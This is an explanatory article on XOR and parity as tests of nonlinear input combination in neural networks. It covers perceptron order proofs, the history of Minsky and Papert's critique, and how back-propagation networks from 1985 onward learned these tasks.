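# XOR and Parity Tasks as Tests of How Neural Networks Combine Inputs

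## What XOR and parity are, and why adding up inputs cannot compute them

Exclusive or (XOR) is a function of two inputs, each either true or false. It is true when exactly one input is true, and false otherwise. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end works this way. Flipping either switch always changes whether the lamp is on, so knowing the position of one switch is not enough to know whether the lamp is on. Parity extends XOR to any number of inputs, and is true when an odd number of them are true.

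Neural network researchers have long studied XOR and parity because no method that weighs each input separately and then adds up the results can compute them. A system that gets XOR right must combine its inputs in another way somewhere. Researchers have given both problems to simulated networks, physical devices, monkeys and language models, and have examined their internal activity to find out how they combine the inputs.

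### Units, hidden layers and readouts

The simplest unit in an artificial neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. Frank Rosenblatt introduced a machine of this type, the perceptron, in 1958. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, described such machines as making decisions by "adding up evidence" and gave a seesaw as an example. Pebbles lie on some of seven evenly spaced points, numbered 1 to 7, with the pivot at point 4. Point i has weight i − 4, so a pebble at the far left adds −3 to the total and one at the far right adds 3. With a threshold of 0, the unit outputs 1 exactly when the seesaw tips to the right. A pebble at point 6 adds 2 to the total wherever the other pebbles lie. This independence makes the scheme simple but also limits what it can compute.

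Networks can also have a hidden layer of units between the input and the output. Each hidden unit takes its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a threshold or some smoother nonlinear function. The output unit then takes the hidden units' values as its inputs. The pattern of activity that an input produces across the hidden units is the network's representation of that input, or its hidden code. In a brain, the counterpart is the pattern of firing across a group of neurons.

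A linear readout computes a weighted sum of the values in a representation and applies a threshold to produce an answer. The last stage of many networks is a linear readout. An experimenter can also add one to a finished network by recording its hidden activity and training a new set of weights to predict some property of the input from the recordings, without changing the network. This is called a linear probe. The network does not use the probe's output, so a successful probe is evidence about what the representation contains but not, by itself, about what the network does with it.

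### Why no weights and threshold give XOR

These are the values of XOR and, for comparison, three other functions, with 1 for true and 0 for false. COPY repeats the first input.

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | AND | OR | COPY x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t computed XOR. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, derive a contradiction from four inequalities, one for each row of the table. In terms of the threshold t they are:

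- 0 ≤ t, because the input (0, 0) must give 0
- w₂ > t, because (0, 1) must give 1
- w₁ > t, because (1, 0) must give 1
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, because (1, 1) must give 0

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, and the fourth inequality fails. Each input must push the total over the threshold by itself, so both together push it further over.

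The problem can also be seen geometrically, with the four inputs as the corners of a square. Two classes of points are linearly separable if a threshold on a weighted sum of the coordinates can tell them apart. In the plane, this means that a straight line separates them. XOR is 1 at both ends of one diagonal and 0 at both ends of the other, and the diagonals cross at the center of the square. The weighted sum at the center is the average of its values at either pair of opposite corners. If a threshold separated the two classes, the sum at the center would have to be both above the threshold and not above it, so XOR is not linearly separable.

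The lecture notes *What Perceptrons Can Compute* list weights that let a single unit compute 14 of the 16 functions of two bits. AND works with weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5. OR works with the same weights and a threshold of 0.5, and COPY x₁ ignores the second input with weights of 1 and 0. The other two functions are XOR and its negation, which is true when the inputs match. With three or more inputs, a single unit cannot compute most functions. It can compute 104 of the 256 functions of three bits, 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four bits, and about 0.002% of the functions of five.

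A single unit can still get any three of the four XOR patterns right, because changing any one entry in the XOR column gives one of the 14 separable functions. OR, for example, differs from XOR only at (1, 1). Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar note that the lowest error rate a single unit can reach on XOR is one in four when the patterns are equally frequent. So 75% accuracy on an XOR task, though well above the 50% expected from guessing, is not evidence that a model has combined the inputs.

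### What XOR has that AND lacks

If a single unit cannot compute most functions of several bits, we need another reason to use XOR as a test. That reason comes from splitting a function into the part that each input contributes separately and the part that depends on the inputs jointly. Statisticians who plan experiments call the joint part an interaction. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes an interaction as how much a change in one variable affects the influence of the others.

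In AND, turning x₂ on leaves the output unchanged when x₁ is 0 and raises it by 1 when x₁ is 1. The effect of x₂ depends on x₁, so AND contains an interaction. But x₂ also has an effect of its own, because turning it on raises the output by one half on average over the two settings of x₁. In XOR, turning x₂ on raises the output by 1 when x₁ is 0 and lowers it by 1 when x₁ is 1. These changes average to zero, so x₂ has no effect of its own, and neither does x₁.

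Writing false as +1 and true as −1, for both the inputs and the output, makes the split exact. XOR then becomes multiplication, x₁x₂, because the product is −1 when exactly one input is −1 and +1 otherwise. (With true as +1 and false as −1, XOR is −x₁x₂.) O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* proves that every such function can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of its inputs, each with a coefficient. A product's coefficient is the average, over all inputs, of the function's output times that product. For XOR, the coefficient of x₁ is the average of x₁x₂ · x₁. Since x₁ times itself is always 1, this is the average of x₂, which is 0. The coefficient of x₂ and the constant are also 0.

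The squares of these numbers, leaving out the constant, add up to the variance of the output, so they also measure how much of the variation comes from the interaction:

| Function | Expression with true = −1 | Share of variance from the interaction | Information from x₁ alone | Information from both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY x₁ | x₁ | none | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| AND | ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂ | one third | 0.31 bits | 0.81 bits |
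| OR | −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ | one third | 0.31 bits | 0.81 bits |
| XOR | x₁x₂ | all | 0 bits | 1 bit |

XOR's expression is unique and contains the product x₁x₂, so no sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂ can equal XOR, however complicated the two functions are. An exercise in a 2021 version of O'Donnell's textbook gives the general result that the longest product in a function's expression has at most k inputs if and only if the function is a weighted sum of functions that each depend on at most k inputs. AND's expression also contains x₁x₂, so AND cannot be a sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂ either, but a single unit can still compute it.

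With inputs coded as 0 and 1, the sum x₁ + x₂ is 0, 1, 1 and 2 over the four input patterns, and a threshold at 1.5 turns it into AND. The threshold is a nonlinear step, and it supplies the interaction between the inputs. It works because each input that is on raises the sum, and the one pattern that must give 1 has the highest sum. For XOR, the best-fitting sum, as found by linear regression, is ½ for all four patterns, so no threshold on it can separate them. XOR is therefore the stricter test, because adding the inputs and applying a threshold can give correct answers on AND but not on all four XOR patterns.

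The last two columns of the table show the same contrast in terms of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning that x₁ is false makes it certain that x₁ AND x₂ is false, but x₁ XOR x₂ is still true in half of the remaining cases. In *Information synergy maximizes the growth rate of heterogeneous groups*, Kemp, Kline and Bettencourt (2024) use logic circuits to model how people pool knowledge, and single out XOR because no individual input carries any information about its output. All of the information is synergy, which means that the inputs provide it only jointly.

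These figures assume that the four patterns are equally frequent. If x₂ is true nine times out of ten and x₁ half the time, then the opposite of x₁ is the right answer nine times out of ten, so x₁ alone carries a good deal of information about the output. A single unit can do better still, reaching 95% accuracy by getting every pattern right except one of the two rare ones. An XOR experiment with unbalanced patterns therefore lets single inputs carry information, even if unintentionally. Kemp and colleagues deliberately let single inputs carry some information in their own model, by having the output follow the XOR rule with a different probability for each input pattern.

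### How a product makes XOR separable

A weighted sum followed by a threshold can compute XOR if the product of the inputs is available as a third input. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023), a mathematical commentary on Minsky and Papert's book, writes XOR in 0 and 1 coding as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. With the product as a third coordinate, the four corners of the square become the points (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which no longer lie in one plane. The weights 1, 1 and −2 give totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a threshold of ½ separates the 0s from the 1s. Minsky and Papert proved that parity of n bits needs a term that depends on all n of them at once.

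When inputs are coded as 0 and 1, the product x₁x₂ equals AND. A linear readout can therefore compute XOR from a representation that contains the two inputs and one unit computing AND, even though no unit in that representation computes XOR.

A hidden layer can supply the extra quantity. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, give a network with two hidden units, one for NAND (the negation of AND) and one for OR. Both are among the 14 functions that a single unit can compute. With the NAND unit listed first, the hidden layer maps (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1) to (0, 1), and both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (1, 1). The two inputs whose XOR is 1 now share the same hidden code, so an output unit can compute XOR of the original inputs by computing AND of the two hidden units. The impossibility proof still holds for the output unit, because it computes AND of the values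 it receives rather than XOR.

### Four questions about any XOR result

A correct XOR answer at the output is compatible with many different internal arrangements. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does anything compute an interaction between the inputs? With balanced patterns, correct answers on all four settle the matter, and so does any reliable accuracy above 75%. With unbalanced patterns the bar is higher, since a single unit can get everything right but the rarest pattern.
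2. Where does the interaction arise, in the network or in the readout? A linear readout cannot make XOR out of separate inputs. If it succeeds on a representation, the representation must already have contained an interaction. A readout with a hidden layer of its own gives no such assurance, because it could compute XOR from a representation that merely copies the inputs. Nor does AND, since a linear readout can produce AND from the bare inputs with its threshold.
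3. Did learning produce the interaction? A hidden unit with randomly chosen weights may happen to compute AND or something like it before any training, and a linear readout could then use it to produce XOR. Only a comparison with the same system before training can show what learning added.
4. Does the system use the interaction? A linear probe may recover XOR from hidden activity that the network's own output weights ignore. To find out, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by silencing the units that carry the interaction and checking whether the behavior changes.

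## The 1969 proof about perceptrons and parity

The XOR proof in the previous section concerns a single unit that receives the two inputs directly. Rosenblatt's perceptrons had another layer of units between the inputs and the output units. In the best known of them, the Mark I, a grid of 20 by 20 light sensors fed 512 "association units", which fed 8 output units. Each association unit received signals from at most 40 of the 400 sensors, according to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991). Training changed only the weights between the association units and the outputs.

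Minsky and Papert studied this design in the abstract. Their perceptron has any number of detectors, each computing some function of the inputs it receives, and one output unit that applies a threshold to the weighted sum of the detectors' outputs. It can compute XOR of two inputs if one detector receives both, because that detector can compute XOR by itself. A detector that receives the whole grid could likewise compute any function of it, so the design is interesting only if there is a limit on what each detector receives. They wrote in the book, "if we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory".

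Researchers already knew that Rosenblatt's training rule would find suitable output weights whenever such weights existed. Minsky and Papert (1967) pointed out in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that the literature had almost nothing on when such weights exist. The paper also contains the parity proof, two years before their book.

### The order of a function

The order of a function is the smallest number k for which some perceptron computes it with detectors that each depend on at most k inputs. The perceptron can use any number of detectors. Functions of order 1 are the linearly separable ones, and XOR has order 2.

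Order is not the number of inputs that a function depends on. AND of a hundred inputs depends on all hundred, yet its order is 1, because the plain sum of the inputs exceeds 99 only when all of them are on. Minsky and Papert worked out the order of a range of functions, some of them about figures drawn on a grid of squares:

| Function | Order |
|---|---|
| At least M inputs are on | 1 |
| Exactly M inputs are on | 2 |
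| XOR of two inputs | 2 |
| The squares that are on form one solid convex figure | at most 3 |
| The squares that are on form a complete circle | at most 4 |
| The squares that are on form one connected figure | grows without limit as the grid grows |
| An odd number of n inputs are on (parity) | n |

Combining two simple functions can raise the order sharply. For example, if A, B and C are equally large groups of inputs, whether A has more inputs on than C is a function of order 1, with weights of 1 for A and −1 for C. Whether B has more inputs on than C is also a function of order 1. But the order of the AND of these two functions grows without limit as the groups get larger. Bruce and Easdown (1992), in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, amended the original proof of this and obtained a stronger result. Functions other than parity can therefore have high order, though parity is the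 easiest case to prove.

### Why parity of n bits has order n

A single detector that receives all n inputs can compute parity, so the order is at most n. To prove that the order is exactly n, suppose that a perceptron computes parity with detectors that each depend on at most k inputs. Four steps then show that k must be at least n.

1. Replace the detectors with masks. A mask is a detector that computes AND of some set of inputs, that is, their product. Any function of k inputs is a weighted sum of masks on those inputs, as the previous section showed for XOR. We can therefore assume that every detector is a mask on at most k inputs.
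2. Average the weights over all reorderings of the inputs. Parity does not depend on which inputs are on, only on how many, so the perceptron still computes parity after any reordering. If the total is above the threshold under every reordering, the average total is above it too, and likewise for totals that are not above it. The averaged weights therefore also compute parity, and they give every mask of the same size the same weight.
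3. Count the masks. When m inputs are on, the number of masks of size j that equal 1 is the number of ways to choose j things from m, which is m(m − 1)…(m − j + 1)/j!. This is a polynomial of degree j in m. The total minus the threshold is then a polynomial P(m) of degree at most k.
4. Count the sign changes. P(m) must be negative at m = 0, positive at 1, negative at 2, and so on up to n. (If some total exactly equals the threshold, raising the threshold very slightly fixes that.) P therefore crosses zero at least n times, and a polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times, so k is at least n.

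The second step is the least obvious, but an example with two inputs illustrates it. With a threshold of 2.5, weights of 1 and 2 compute AND. So do weights of 2 and 1, and so does the average of the two pairs, 1.5 and 1.5. The step would fail for a function such as COPY x₁, whose output can change when the inputs are swapped.

For n = 2, the polynomial m(2 − m) − ½ has the right signs, since its values at m = 0, 1 and 2 are −½, ½ and −½. If each detector depended on only one input, P(m) would be a straight line, which cannot rise above zero and then fall below it again. Each input is 0 or 1 and therefore equals its own square, so substituting m = x₁ + x₂ into m(2 − m) gives x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. This is the XOR formula from the previous section, with the same threshold of ½.

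For n = 3, the same polynomial still works at m = 0, 1 and 2, but at m = 3 it gives −3½ where parity requires a positive value. A parabola has no third crossing to offer. A cubic does: (m − ½)(m − 1½)(m − 2½) has the values −15/8, 3/8, −3/8 and 15/8. One way to build parity of three inputs from masks is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

which equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 as the number of inputs that are on goes from 0 to 3.

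The weights 1, −2 and 4 keep doubling in size as n grows. Minsky and Papert proved that masks need this growth to keep the totals for odd and even inputs a fixed distance apart. They also proved that a perceptron made only of masks needs every mask to compute parity, about a million for 20 inputs. Learning the largest weight would take at least 2ⁿ presentations of the pattern with every input on.

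This exponential growth comes from the choice of masks, however. The 1967 paper also gives a formula for building any function of m, the number of inputs that are on, from detectors of the form "m is at least j". For parity, the formula takes the detector for "at least 1", subtracts the one for "at least 2", adds the one for "at least 3", and so on. This needs only n detectors, with weights of 1 and −1, but each detector receives all n inputs. A better choice of detectors can remove the exponential growth, but parity still requires a detector that depends on every input.

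### Parity as a measure of how many inputs are combined

An ordinary computer can easily compute parity by reading the inputs one at a time and flipping a single stored bit whenever it meets a 1. In the book, Minsky and Papert stressed that simple programs could handle all the patterns that their perceptrons could not. The difficulty is specific to machines that examine parts of the input in parallel and then add up the results.

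For that kind of machine, "exactly one input is on" has order 2 whether there are three inputs or three hundred. Parity of n bits has order n, the highest possible for n inputs, so each added bit forces some detector to combine one more input. A researcher can therefore set how much combination a task demands by choosing n. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, described the book's method in similar terms, writing that "instead of asking whether nets are good, we asked what they are good for." On this view, a machine's performance is evidence about the structure of the task as well as about the machine.

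The proof applies only to getting every pattern right. The parabola above gets just one of the eight three-bit patterns wrong, and for n bits, a polynomial of degree n − 1 can have the right sign for every pattern except the one where m = n. For ten bits, detectors limited to nine inputs can therefore get 1,023 of the 1,024 patterns right. Similarly, a single unit can get 75% of the XOR patterns right.

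The proof also assumes one layer of detectors before the sum. With more layers, a network can compute the parity of four bits by splitting them into two pairs, taking the XOR of each pair, and then taking the XOR of the two results. The output still depends on all four inputs, but no unit needs more than a few connections.

### What the book proved and what it conjectured

Researchers knew well before 1969 that a perceptron cannot compute XOR, though most retellings reduce the book to that statement. Olazaran documents that they also knew the remedy, an extra unit between input and output. Rosenblatt had acknowledged the limits of the simple perceptron and repeatedly discussed its trouble with connectedness, the task of telling whether a figure is in one piece.

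The book also included theorems about how the required order grows with input size for parity, connectedness and other properties. In a later online comment, Minsky complained that readers had missed this, and that the parity result went beyond showing that parity is not linearly separable. He wrote that a perceptron whose detectors are threshold neurons needs many of them connected to every point of the input. He added that back-propagation, which later made it practical to train hidden units, refuted none of the theorems, because they concern whether suitable weights exist, not how to find them. He is right about parity, because a network with one hidden layer can compute it exactly only if some hidden unit receives every input, however the network is trained.

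The book contains no theorem about learning in deeper networks. Researchers in the 1960s lacked a rule for adjusting the weights into hidden units. Minsky and Papert wrote that they saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, to carry over to machines with many layers. They gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. This short passage is the only part of the book that bears directly on whether to continue work on such networks.

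Perceptron researchers also objected to the choice of target. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt at Cornell, wrote in a 1970 review that enthusiasts were more interested in perceptrons with several layers and feedback, and had treated the simple machine as a first step. He also remarked that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so failing at parity is not a fault in a model of human perception. The same point applies to any use of parity as a test, because a system can be good at perception without doing much of the kind of input combining that parity measures.

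### Did the proof end neural network research?

According to the Open University, the book is often credited with ending generous funding for perceptrons, and a general slump in artificial intelligence followed. Lehigh University's library exhibit page *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* describes XOR as a main flaw that the book identified and links the critique to a temporary loss of interest in neural networks.

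The dates fit this story badly. Of the three main American groups that Olazaran studied, two had left the field before 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford moved to signal processing in the mid-1960s, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when funding for its machine ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt continued until his death in 1971, but without the money for a large machine. His main sponsor was the Office of Naval Research, where Marvin Denicoff worked. Denicoff told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. He put the office's grants at $40,000 to $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, but it backed the rival approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols by rules. Growth in American science funding had also slowed from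 about 1965.

Publication dates do not settle the matter, though, because the arguments were circulating earlier. Olazaran finds that many of them were well known by the mid-1960s and had already hurt the field, and the parity proof was in print by 1967. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in those years, later recalled the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's opposition. Minsky said in a 1981 profile that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book "put a stop to those". Both men took part in the dispute, and Minsky made his claim when neural networks were still out of favor and it reflected well on him.

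Olazaran argues that the book gave the last push to a decline already under way. Its theorems covered only one layer of detectors and didn't show that all neural networks were a dead end. In the abstract of a later paper, Olazaran attributes the belief that they did to the rise of symbolic AI, whose institutions gained legitimacy from the absence of a credible rival. This seems the most plausible account because it explains why readers applied a result about restricted machines to unrestricted ones. On this account, XOR explains little of the decline, since everyone concerned already knew about it.

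Neural network research did not stop, either. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes neural networks as banished from most computer science departments but not killed, with much of the work on pattern recognition taking place in engineering schools. Researchers in Europe and Japan also continued through the 1970s. It is also doubtful that AI as a whole slumped. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* reports that the main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Those figures cover all of AI, so they don't rule out a steep decline in one branch.

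By 1988 neural networks were back in fashion, and Minsky and Papert reissued the book with a new prologue and epilogue. They argued that progress on perceptrons had already stalled for lack of theory when the book first appeared. In an essay that year, Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the work and a wish to stop money and effort going into misleading applications. He also maintained that AI researchers had misused the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, though more than half of it was about things perceptrons can do. Olazaran treats this as a tactical retreat, made once the revival had given Minsky and Papert a reason to distance themselves from that verdict.

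The 1988 additions also contain a separate objection about scale. As Papert summarized it, the new networks had succeeded only on toy-sized problems, including XOR, and no theory showed that their performance would hold up at realistic sizes. The order theorem, by contrast, had established how a requirement grows with n. Learning parity of two bits is not by itself evidence of how the difficulty of learning grows with the number of bits.

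## The hidden units that back-propagation found for XOR and parity in 1985

In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) described the missing rule for training hidden units, now known as back-propagation, and noted that two other researchers were working on similar rules. Their simulations begin with XOR and then turn to parity.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams chose XOR because its least similar inputs must produce the same answer. A network without hidden units tends to give similar outputs to similar inputs, which lets it respond sensibly to patterns it was not trained on. In XOR, however, (0, 0) and (1, 1) differ in both positions but need the same answer, while (0, 0) and (0, 1) differ in only one position and need different answers. The network therefore has to recode the inputs so that patterns with the same answer become more alike.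 XOR is also part of harder problems such as binary addition, where the last digit of the sum is the XOR of the two numbers' last digits.

### How back-propagation trains a hidden unit

Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, which works like a threshold with the sign reversed. It then passes the total s through the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when s is 0. A hard threshold would not work because the learning rule uses the rate at which the output changes with s, and with a hard threshold that rate is zero except at the threshold itself.

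For each training pattern, the network computes its output o, and the rule gives the output unit an error signal of (t − o) × o(1 − o), where t is the target. A hidden unit has no target, so the rule passes the error signal back along the connection. The hidden unit's error signal is the output unit's signal times the weight between them, times h(1 − h), where h is the hidden unit's output. Every weight then changes by the product of a constant learning rate, the error signal of the receiving unit, and the output of the sending unit. Many of these small steps lower the squared error. The starting weights are small random numbers, because hidden units that began with identical weights would receive identical error signals and never become different.

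### The XOR network after 558 sweeps

Rumelhart and colleagues printed the weights of one trained network. It has a single hidden unit, and the two inputs also connect directly to the output unit. Training took 558 sweeps through the four patterns at a learning rate of 0.5. The hidden unit has a bias of 2.2 and a weight of −6.4 from each input. The output unit has a bias of 6.3, a weight of −4.2 from each input and a weight of −9.4 from the hidden unit. These weights give the following values:

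| Input | Total at hidden unit | Hidden output | Total at output unit | Output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.2 | 0.90 | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | −4.2 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| (1, 1) | −10.6 | 0.00 | −2.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

The targets are 0.1 and 0.9 because a logistic unit could reach exactly 0 or 1 only with infinite weights.

The hidden unit is on only when both inputs are off, and it then lowers the output unit's total. When one input comes on, its direct connection takes 4.2 from that total, but it also switches off the hidden unit, which adds back 8.3, so the total rises by 4.1. When the other input comes on as well, it too takes away 4.2, but the hidden unit is already off, so almost nothing is added back and the total falls by 4.1. Because of the hidden unit, the same input can raise or lower the output, depending on the other input.

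In the same report, Rumelhart and colleagues had worked out an XOR network by hand, with a hidden unit that computes AND. They described the trained network as a sort of mirror image of it. Both networks work because their hidden units include the product x₁x₂. AND equals x₁x₂, and the trained unit's "neither input is on" equals 1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂. Training must have produced this unit, since the logistic function is almost a straight line when the starting weights are small, and a linear function of the inputs has no product term.

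### Did two of the runs end in a local minimum?

Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and reported two failures. Both occurred in networks with two hidden units and no direct connections from the inputs to the output. In the failed state, the network answered (0, 0) and (1, 0) correctly but gave 0.5 for (0, 1) and (1, 1). It remained in this state after 6,587 presentations of each pattern at a learning rate of 0.25, and further training only made the weights larger. They called this state a local minimum, a point where no small change of the weights lowers the error although a better solution exists elsewhere. They also reported that a learning rate of 0.5 or more got the network out of this state.

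Later analyses showed that the 1985 failure was not caused by a local minimum. Bland's *Learning XOR* (1998) examined points that Lisboa and Perantonis had claimed as local minima in 1991, including some with the same pattern of outputs as the 1985 failure, allowing for a swap of the two inputs. Starting from one of these, 100,000 steps of back-propagation barely reduced the error. Bland then used a program that searches for a path to a known solution in tiny steps, none of which may raise the error. It found paths to two different solutions. The point was a saddle, where the error rises in some directions and falls in others, and back-propagation was moving slowly because the error surface there is nearly flat.

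A search of this kind cannot rule out every local minimum, but Hamey (1998) gave a proof that there are none in *XOR has no local minima*. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers describe whole regions of local minima in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, but they count flat areas of the error surface as local minima. Their regions occur where a hidden unit is saturated, with its output stuck at 0 or 1, for at least two patterns, which in exact arithmetic requires infinite weights. They conclude that a path leads steadily downhill to zero error from any finite weights, including those of the 1985 failures. On a computer, rounding can saturate a unit at finite weights, which is consistent with their remark that experiments with higher precision find fewer "local minima".

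Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, sketched a proof that the design with one hidden unit and direct connections has no local minima and that training reaches zero error with probability one. This agrees with the 1985 runs, where that design never failed. Adding hidden units does not always help, however. In *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network* (1999), they found a region of local minima with nonzero error in a network with three hidden units.

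Back-propagation may not find a downhill path even when one exists. Bland also started training from 2,744 points, one for each combination of functions that the three units can compute. Sixteen were already solutions. Back-propagation reached a solution from 408 of the others, about 15%, and did not move at all from 414. These starting weights were large, which leaves much of the surface almost flat. Smaller weights gave fewer failures, so the low success rate is consistent with two failures in hundreds of runs from small random weights. A failed run on XOR is weak evidence about what the network can represent, because the same network may succeed from other starting weights.

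### XOR as a measure of learning speed

Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, measured how the number of hidden units affected the time needed to learn XOR in the network without direct connections from input to output. On average, networks with two hidden units needed about 245 presentations of the patterns, and those with 32 needed about 120. The formula 280 − 33 log₂ H, where H is the number of hidden units, fits the results up to about 40 units, so each doubling saves about 33 presentations. A likely reason is that a larger layer starts with more random units, some of which already compute something close to a useful function. The learning rate had a larger effect. With eight hidden units, raising it from 0.1 to 0.75 cut the average from about 450 presentations to 68, but still higher rates made learning unstable.

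The benchmark file *XOR*, maintained by Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University, describes XOR as the most popular learning benchmark in the literature of the time. It also shows that reported learning times are hard to compare. For the network with two hidden units, trained by standard back-propagation, the file lists Chauvin's average of 245 sweeps and another researcher's 539. For the network with one hidden unit and direct connections, it gives an average of 3,063 sweeps over five runs, more than five times the 558 that Rumelhart and colleagues reported for their example. Studies differed in their settings and in how close to the target an output had to be to count as correct, so a faster time on XOR could come from a better learning rule or merely from better settings.

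### A network that counts

Rumelhart and colleagues also trained networks on parity of two to eight bits, mostly without direct connections, so that everything the output unit received came through the hidden layer. Their example has four inputs and four hidden units, and it learned the task after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns. The next table gives its hidden code, with 1 for a hidden unit that is on:

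| Inputs that are on | Number of such patterns | Hidden code | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1111 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1011 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1010 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0010 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0000 | 0 |

Each additional active input switches off one more hidden unit, whichever input it is. The 16 input patterns therefore produce only five hidden codes. For example, 0011 and 1100 produce the same code even though they share no active input. With output weights of −1, −1, 1 and 1, from left to right, the codes for zero to four active inputs give totals of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and a threshold of ½ gives the right answers. Every hidden unit receives all four inputs, as the parity theorem would suggest.

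Minsky and Papert had already given essentially the same solution, as the previous section described. In their 1986 book chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that they had not discovered the parity solution before running the learning procedure on the problem. The training examples contain only input patterns and right answers, without a count of the active inputs.

The count can be seen only in the hidden units, because a network could get all 16 patterns right without counting. A network with eight hidden units could use one unit to detect each of the eight patterns with an odd number of inputs on. Its hidden code would then represent which pattern had occurred rather than how many inputs were on. Four hidden units are too few for this solution, so the count may result as much from the size of the hidden layer as from the learning rule. The output unit must still convert the count to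 parity by giving the same answer for one active input and three active inputs, which have different hidden codes.

### How the cost of learning parity grows

Minsky and Papert's objection about scale can be checked for parity. Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, found that training time rises roughly as 4ⁿ for n from 2 to 8. According to *Parity*, another of Fahlman's benchmark files, they gave each network twice as many hidden units as inputs, to make it less likely to get stuck. Their average times were:

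| Bits | Patterns in a full sweep | Single-pattern presentations | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 95 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,200 | 75 |
| 6 | 64 | 20,000 | 312 |
| 8 | 256 | 500,000 | 1,953 |

Each extra bit doubles the number of patterns and roughly doubles the number of sweeps through them, so the total number of pattern presentations roughly quadruples. Tesauro and Janssens used an average that gives extra weight to fast runs, so typical runs may have been slower. Fahlman's quickprop rule needed far fewer sweeps, about 172 for eight bits, but that number also nearly doubled with each bit. On this evidence, Minsky and Papert were right to worry about scale, at least for parity trained on every pattern.

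### The objection that nothing is held out

Learning is often tested on examples set aside from training, but the XOR and parity experiments set none aside. According to the *Parity* file, training generally continues until the network gets all 2ⁿ patterns right. Parity is also an unusual function to learn from examples because changing any single bit reverses the answer. Generalizing from the most similar patterns, which works well on many ordinary tasks, therefore gives the wrong answer every time.

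If one of the four XOR patterns is held out of training, the other three fit exactly two functions of two inputs, XOR itself and one that a single unit can compute. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers estimated that a network with random weights computes XOR about 0.5% of the time if it has one hidden unit and 0.13% of the time if it has two. They concluded that a network trained on fewer than four patterns would almost always learn the other function.

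Thornton (1996), in *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, tested four-bit parity with one of the 16 patterns left out of training. The networks had between 3 and 80 hidden units, and each size had 20 runs that learned the other 15 patterns almost perfectly. On the missing pattern they did considerably worse than chance. Removing a pattern biases the remaining ones toward the wrong answer for it. Suppose the missing pattern is 1111, whose correct answer is 0. Among the seven remaining patterns whose first input is on, four have the answer 1 and three have the answer 0, and the same holds for the other three inputs. Each input taken alone therefore slightly favors the wrong answer for 1111, and so do its four nearest neighbors, which all have the answer 1.

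Thornton described earlier demonstrations that back-propagation solves parity as misleading. A network that coded only how many inputs were on would correctly classify a missing pattern with two inputs on, because five patterns with the same count and the same answer remain in the training set. Thornton's networks evidently did not form such a code, at least not reliably, so fitting the examples does not by itself lead a network to count. In *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*, Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma report that a modified version of back-propagation, using one hidden layer, learned twelve-bit parity without a human expert defining intermediate steps.

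The objection is sound if XOR and parity are meant to test generalization, but Rumelhart and colleagues wanted to know what internal representations training would create, which doesn't require holding out any patterns. A network that gets all four XOR patterns right must have learned an interaction between the inputs, and how it computes that interaction can be read from its weights. Testing fairly whether a network can infer parity from part of the table requires enough bits that many patterns remain unseen while every input still appears equally often with each answer.

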